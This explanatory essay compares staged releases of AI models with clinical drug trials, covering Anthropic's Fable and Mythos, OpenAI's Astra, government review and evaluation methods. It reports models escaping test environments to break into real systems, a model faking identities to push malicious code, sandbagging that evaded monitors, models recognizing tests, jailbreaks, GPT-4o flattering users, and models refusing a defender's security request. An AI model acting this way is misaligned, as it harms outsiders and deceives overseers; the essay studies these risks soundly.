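In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors to submit a diversity action plan for each Phase III trial. When the FDA published draft guidance in June 2024, it explained that sponsors must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them and describe how they will meet them. Sponsors can apply for a waiver. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Issues Overdue Guidance on Diversity Action Plans* notes that failing to submit a required plan could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

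None of this is in force, because the FDA has not published final guidance. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the duty covers only trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after that guidance is published, and the law required the FDA to publish it by the end of June 2025. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* reported that the agency took the draft off its website after President Trump's executive order against diversity programmes. A court ordered the government to restore the page. In September 2026, FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was still marked as a draft, with a notice that the administration rejects some of the restored content. Congress has not repealed the requirement, so final guidance would still start the 180-day period.

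Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have addressed much of what went wrong with spironolactone. A sponsor could have met its goals for age, sex, race and ethnicity and still excluded everyone with poor kidney function, because the draft only urged sponsors to consider other characteristics. The 2025 guidance does cover kidney disease, but sponsors don't have to follow it.

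## How AI models are released in stages

AI companies also release their most capable models in stages. They test a new model in isolation, then open it to their own staff, then to selected outside organizations, and finally to the public. As in drug trials, each group is usually larger than the last. But a drug mostly endangers the people who take it, while the main danger of an AI model is to other people. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software could help a criminal attack a hospital that has never used the model.

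An early example was GPT-2, a program for writing text that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so at first it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after it had looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that people rated the full version's texts only slightly more credible than those of the next largest version.

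Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI couldn't withdraw a version after publishing it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic don't offer their best models for download. Users send requests over the internet instead, so the companies can admit them in groups, watch for misuse and cut off access if something goes wrong.

### The stages beside the drug phases

| Stage | Who is exposed | Main question | Who decides to start it | What can stop it |
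|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: animal and laboratory tests | No people | What is a safe first dose, and which organs are at risk? | Sponsor | Severe harm in animals |
| AI: tests before any use | Nobody, if the test environment is sealed | What could the model do, and does it respect restrictions? | Company | The company's own safety rules |
| Drug: Phase I | 20 to 80 people | Which doses do people tolerate? | Sponsor, with an ethics board's approval and no FDA objection | Stopping rules or a clinical hold |
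| AI: use inside the company | Staff and the company's systems | Does the model behave acceptably in real work? | Company | A failed test or an alert from a monitoring system |
| Drug: Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | As in Phase I | Poor results or a clinical hold |
| AI: access for vetted outsiders | Dozens to hundreds of organizations | How useful is the model, and what safeguards does it need? | Company, sometimes after talks with the government | The company withdraws access |
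| Drug: Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | As in Phase I | Harm, futility or a clinical hold |
| Drug: general sale | Everyone who gets a prescription | Is there substantial evidence that the drug works and is safe? | FDA | FDA refuses approval |
| AI: general release | Up to hundreds of millions of users | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Company | The company's own rules or, in one case, export controls |
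| Drug: Phase IV | Everyone who gets a prescription | Which harms did the trials miss? | Sponsor or FDA | FDA withdraws approval |
| AI: monitoring after release | All users | Which failures and kinds of misuse did the tests miss? | Company | The company adds safeguards or withdraws the model |

The AI sequence has no close equivalent to Phase III. An AI company can expand access from a few hundred chosen organizations to the whole public without running a large controlled comparison.

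The vetted outsiders also differ in role from patients in a trial, since companies choose them because they are trustworthy and have important systems to protect, not because they resemble later users. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that one purpose of restricting a model is to give the software industry time to prepare. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

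An AI company can also give the same model to different groups with different safeguards. The nearest equivalent for drugs is restricted prescribing. American doctors can now prescribe thalidomide for a few diseases, but only through a programme that registers doctors and patients and requires pregnancy tests for women who could conceive.

### Claude Mythos and Fable

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

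By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The expansion was based partly on experience from the previous stage, mostly about how useful the model was. The announcement contains no figures on misuse or leaks among the first partners.

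In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". One week later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public and said its new safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". It had been working on them for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them in the month before launch. Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the decisive tests finished during that week.

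Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and came out on the same day. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems called classifiers to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only partners in the existing programme could use it.

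The evidence for releasing Fable came mainly from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn as saying that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

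The decision to release the model to the public therefore rested on new safeguards and tests of those safeguards, not on the partners' two months of use. The partners were trusted organizations using an earlier model for the same work that Fable blocks, so their experience could not show how well Fable's classifiers would withstand hostile users. A drug company would be doing something similar if it tested one compound in Phase II and then sold a related one, with a new safety ingredient that had been tested only in laboratories.

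At launch, Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. By August it was loosening some of Fable's restrictions, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures for Astra Model* (2026). On September 1 it replaced both models with upgraded versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

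### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, under its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published years earlier, in December 2023. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then strengthen safeguards during development as well as before release.

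On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused all internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger.

OpenAI had also interrupted training after a security incident in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

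During the delay, OpenAI gathered two kinds of evidence, the first about what Astra could do. The model got a perfect score on a standard hacking benchmark, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The new evidence made the model look more dangerous, so the case for releasing it had to depend on safeguards.

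The second kind of evidence was about those safeguards. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added classifiers and monitoring. It also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

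OpenAI's staff used Astra before outsiders did. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model first had to pass alignment tests, and its use was then restricted for a period before more employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI based its public monitoring system on the one it had developed for internal use.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI called the trend serious but released the model, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. Six days after launch, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

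OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that ordinary subscribers could then use Astra for office tasks and coding, but not in the normal chat window. A stage that lasts a few days may reveal crashes or overloaded servers, but is too short to reveal much about misuse. OpenAI based its decision to offer Astra widely mainly on the internal tests and the new safeguards.

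OpenAI was more cautious with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It gave full access to a small group of testers responsible for protecting important infrastructure, including the US government. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company would watch how the model performed in this group and expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". This is closer to a phase of a drug trial, because the next step depends on what happens in the current one. But a trial protocol must define success in advance, and "the right calibration" is too vague to do that.

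### Harm during testing

The incident that interrupted OpenAI's training happened in July 2026, at what should have been the safest stage. The company was running a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

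A model can be at its most dangerous during such a test, because testers may switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack something to find out what it can do. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Toxicologists similarly give rats far more of a drug than any patient will take, but this doesn't endanger people outside the lab.

Other organizations had similar accidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. A news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's congressional website describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Mythos model invented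 online identities and used them to press people to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The institute said no harm resulted.

The men injured by TGN1412 had at least agreed to take an experimental drug, and an ethics committee had reviewed the trial. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the people running the open-source project did not know they were dealing with an AI model. The testers did not expect to involve any of these people, so they had no reason to ask for their consent beforehand.

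Trials of live vaccines are a better comparison, because a weakened virus can spread from a volunteer to family members who haven't consented to the risk. Researchers therefore measure how much virus participants shed, and sometimes isolate the volunteers. AI testers likewise have to protect outsiders by containing the model and noticing quickly if it escapes.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity, much like a stopping rule in a Phase I trial. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is considerable but easy to justify after a break-in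 that went unnoticed for a week.

### Testing on people in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates tests that deliberately involve the public. The rules apply when a company tests an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, in real conditions before putting it on the market.

The company must send a testing plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. This approval by default is much like the rule for an IND in the United States. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

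Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so that a job applicant the software wrongly rejects can still be considered. Drug trials can't offer this protection because some harms, such as liver failure, can't be reversed. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved. After a serious incident, the company has to reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

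These rules would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because they protect people a company knowingly includes in a test, and the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing in a company's own laboratory before release. Large general-purpose models such as Fable and Astra fall under a different part of the Act. Their makers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release. The European Commission can later ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

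### Who controls the release

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to widen access to Fable and Astra, under rules they wrote themselves. Drug companies also decide when to start the next phase, but they can't change the legal requirements for selling a drug. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. That argument is reasonable for a single company, but it is also a good reason for rules that bind every company.

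Companies also have a financial interest in releasing models early. Nolan notes that Fable appeared just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. There is no evidence that the filing affected the decision to release it. But if a drug company launched a product soon after such a filing, investors and patients would at least know that the FDA had examined it first.

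Some people want a similar check for AI. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were considering an executive order under which new models would reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has also called for drug-style approval.

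The order President Trump signed on June 2 did much less. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and the final order up to 30. Trump had worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China.

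Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", a stage that comes before public release. Michigan Public, like other news outlets, describes the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order's wording, the Mythos models would have been reviewed before the first partners got access in April, rather than before the public did in June.

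An IND also gives the government 30 days, but the FDA can stop the trial during that time. The AI order gives officials no such power and expressly rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. A company may decline to take part, or release its model even if the government's testers find something alarming.

### The export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to restrict a model that was already on sale. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security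 concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed the safeguards, and Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration.

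Those other models served as a control group. If they could do the same thing, the report was weak evidence that Fable had made attacks easier, though it showed that somebody had got past a safeguard within days of launch. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and officials lifted the controls on June 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to this classifier alone, and the original launch had also depended on a new safeguard.

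A clinical hold can be just as sudden, but the FDA may impose one only on grounds set out in regulations and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress creates a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new model. That is probably right, since no developer has yet made a model that nobody can jailbreak.

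The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the new arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It dislikes FDA-style approval and expects an AI version to favour companies with political connections. But it considers the new arrangement worse than FDA approval in some ways, because the FDA must follow an established process and give technical reasons, while nobody knows what would make an AI model safe enough to release. Cato also points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit that model to vetted partners at first.

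Cato's complaint about secrecy is convincing. Its claim that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests is less convincing, at least judging by what happened with Fable. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still restricted the model. Taking part in the tests may therefore offer other companies little protection.

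Officials briefed selected companies on the voluntary scheme in August, but Axios reported that the companies did not yet know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what the government hoped to learn from it. A drug company can look up all three before it files an IND.

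## Whether the reasoning behind clinical trials works for AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable and Astra mainly because the models and their safeguards had done well in tests. Similarly, a drug company asks the FDA to infer from 3,000 trial participants what will happen to later patients. That inference works reasonably well for drugs, although trials miss rare harms and enrol unusually healthy people. For AI models, some parts of the inference are stronger than for drugs, and other parts fail.

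### Rare failures and hostile users

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a new model and see no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A drug with that limit could still injure 600 of 2 million patients. A popular AI model can have a billion conversations, so the same limit would allow 300,000 failures. To lower that to 100, testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure. That is expensive but possible, because software can write the prompts and grade the answers, whereas no drug company could enrol 30 million people.

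The rule of three also applies only if the test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have, and they rarely are. Testers write many prompts themselves or choose ones that made earlier models fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate in such a test doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Testers also can't write prompts for problems they haven't thought of.

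Hostile users add to the problem because they search for prompts that produce dangerous answers, whereas patients hardly ever try to make a drug hurt people. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. Model A does so at random, whatever the prompt, while Model B does so every time it receives one unusual kind of prompt and never otherwise. A test of 10,000 random conversations has a 63% chance of revealing the problem in either model. But an attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to get a dangerous answer from Model A, while anyone who learned which kind of prompt triggers Model B could get one every time.

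### Forecasting failures before release

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer, rather than checking whether it produced one on a single try. Many prompts that a model nearly always refuses still occasionally produce a dangerous answer. The riskiest prompt in a large collection is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and the increase follows a regular pattern. If *p* is the riskiest prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer, −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

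In this invented example, testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Riskiest prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 1 time in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 1 time in 49 |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures. In real tests on dangerous chemistry and biology, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Similarly, doctors use Hy's law to estimate a harm that is too rare to see, based on a sign they can measure.

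The method assumes that later prompts will be like the test prompts and that attackers won't change their approach when it fails. Real attackers do change it, so the forecasts probably understate the risk from skilled attackers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) worked on the problem that test prompts differ from ordinary use. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed it, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what had happened after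 launch.

When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replay had predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For some failures, the replay could also be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of especially difficult prompts. On those failures, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. But the replay's predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than simply assuming that each failure would stay as common as before. The replay was more useful for failures whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

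The replay's worst error was on a model that used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the replay and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

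Even with better engineering, replaying old conversations will probably miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. The old conversations also reflect what people asked an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things. Drug researchers have a similar problem when doctors prescribe a drug to patients unlike those in the trial.

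Replays are hardest when a model can take actions such as changing files or sending messages. An unreleased model with access to real systems could cause the damage that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the systems' responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses a similar method to test customer service software. The method caught faults before they reached customers, but it couldn't show how the software would affect real accounts, so the bank still needs live tests.

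OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks before releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for its predecessor.

Outsiders can't normally use a company's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using it, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better. That is weak evidence, though an independent auditor could collect it without the company's help.

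### Cheap repetition, exact copies and quick withdrawal

AI researchers can make some comparisons that are impossible in drug trials. In most drug trials, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so differences between patients make the drug's effect harder to measure. AI researchers can give the same conversation to an old model and a new one, and repeat the test a hundred times without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

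Copies of a model are also identical, so researchers don't have to wonder whether the copy they tested was typical. But every copy has the same flaws. A drug may injure only people with a particular gene variant, while a prompt that makes one copy fail is likely to make them all fail.

Companies can also withdraw a model much faster than a drug. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and causes serious harm in one of every million. If the company notices and withdraws the model after three days, there will have been about 300 harms, compared with 3,000 after a month. A company that can act quickly can reasonably release a model on weaker evidence, provided the harm isn't catastrophic. This argument fails if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can keep running their own copies.

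An AI company can scan every conversation for signs of trouble, while drug regulators often have to wait for a doctor to suspect that a drug caused harm and report it. But the company usually can't see what a user did after the conversation. It might detect that a model gave bad medical advice and never learn whether the user followed it.

### Models that recognize a test

A tablet works the same way in a trial as at home, even if the patient behaves differently, but an AI model may act differently when it detects a test. Many tests are easy to detect. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

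If a model can recognize tests, a result with no failures can be much weaker evidence than it appears. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Only 100 of 10,000 test conversations would then provide any evidence about ordinary use. With no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. A rate of 3 in 100 would mean 30 million failures in a billion conversations.

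The worst case is probably far from the truth for most models. Being able to recognize a test when asked doesn't show that a model thinks about being tested or changes its behaviour. But Williams and colleagues also found that in tests of whether GPT-5.2 would deceive or cheat, its written reasoning considered how others were overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning was also judged to affect its decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

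To blind a model, testers have to make the test look like real use, and replaying real conversations seems to do this fairly well. On all three of the researchers' measures, the rate of signs that the model thought it was being tested differed between replays and real use by a factor of at most 2.6. However, replays contain mostly ordinary requests. To find out what a model would do if it had a rare chance to cause serious harm, testers still need artificial situations, which the model is most likely to recognize as tests.

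### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had gone through several stages of testing. Automated tests generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions of a product. These users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

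OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so testing with more users would only have measured the wrong endpoint more precisely. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so it was judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to improve. Encainide and flecainide likewise improved the surrogate endpoint by reducing extra heartbeats, but they killed patients.

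OpenAI had no formal test for flattery before a launch. It promised to add one and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users rate the model well. It also planned an extra testing stage in which volunteers give feedback. This may help, but these volunteers are probably unlike people who turn to ChatGPT in distress.

### Products that change between stages

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have produced the flattery. Similarly, some drugs that are safe on their own are dangerous when combined. Five optional changes give a company 32 possible combinations to test.

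OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that other companies may also retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either can change its risks. A drug company tests and sells the same molecule, but it is often unclear when an altered AI model has become a new product. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a single version of a model was in use than between one version and the next. OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation.

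Companies can deal with much of this by repeating automated tests for every version. Nubank, for example, can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes. Studies of how a model affects people are much harder to repeat, because recruiting people takes weeks and effects take months to appear.

### Harm to people who never use the model

If a company randomly gave half of its one million volunteers access to a new model, ten of those with access might use it to defraud 1,000 strangers each. The victims would be as likely to be in the control group as in the group with access, and most would be in neither. Researchers who compared the two groups' losses from fraud would find no difference, although the model had contributed to 10,000 crimes.

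Researchers can solve part of the problem by comparing whole groups, such as schools, companies or towns. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at a large American university. Students in class sections with access to an AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections of the same course without it, and took part much less in the course's online activities. Comparing sections can also capture effects on students who never opened the tutor, for example if class discussions became less lively.

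Such trials provide less information per person. If classes have 40 students each, and differences between classes account for 10% of the variation in grades, statisticians divide the number of students by 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. A trial of 2,379 students would then be about as informative as one that assigned 490 students individually.

The result for one tutor may not apply to another. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with one by the same researcher, in which a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling younger pupils. Results also depend on the endpoint. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which those given access to ChatGPT did better work on an assignment. This doesn't contradict the trial that measured final grades, because students can produce better work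 with AI and still learn less.

Comparing whole groups, such as schools or towns, doesn't help with the worst fears about AI. A virus made with a model's help would spread far beyond those groups, and no ethics committee would allow a trial that risked it. Researchers therefore measure whether AI makes people better at the work involved, which is an earlier step.

### Trials of dangerous biology

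Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no classifiers to block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The researchers registered the endpoint in advance, and the people judging success didn't know who had used AI.

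Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because the confidence interval ran from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 320 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. People with AI got further through many of the intermediate steps. When the researchers combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the result was also compatible with no effect.

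Tests done on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. A computer test is a surrogate endpoint for practical work, and the laboratory trial suggests that it may greatly overstate how much AI helps with that work.

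However, the laboratory result is already out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice had often misled the participants. The 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. A drug doesn't improve after its trial, but people may use the result of an AI trial to judge models much more capable than those tested.

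Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to an account by one of its researchers published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is cheap beside a pivotal drug trial, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial revealed a danger, companies would strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. This seems a sensible compromise for models that companies host themselves, but it wouldn't work for downloadable ones.

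Some companies run trials with human participants before they release a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants wrote attack plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model clearly helped only with radiological weapons.

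Gupta and colleagues also had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. This comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, and people might have improved their plans anyway with another day.

Small trials can look reassuring because they can't detect much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the company Reflection, in which ten people planned a dangerous biology project with its new model, Beam, and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even if nobody in one group had produced a workable plan, the difference would have been significant only if at least five of the ten people in the other group had produced one.

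Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense because a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But small increases can build up. If each new model helped attackers 10% more than the last, and each trial was too small to detect the increase, the help would nearly double after seven models. Statisticians worry about the same problem in non-inferiority trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before. Comparing every model with the same baseline, such as the internet alone, would avoid this.

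Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure people's skill, not how often attacks happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Researchers can count strokes to confirm that lowering blood pressure prevents them, but nobody can check this forecast in the same way.

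### Medical AI

Medical AI should be the easiest kind to test like a drug, because it has a defined use and its benefits and harms fall mainly on patients. Yet companies rarely test it that way. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Just 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

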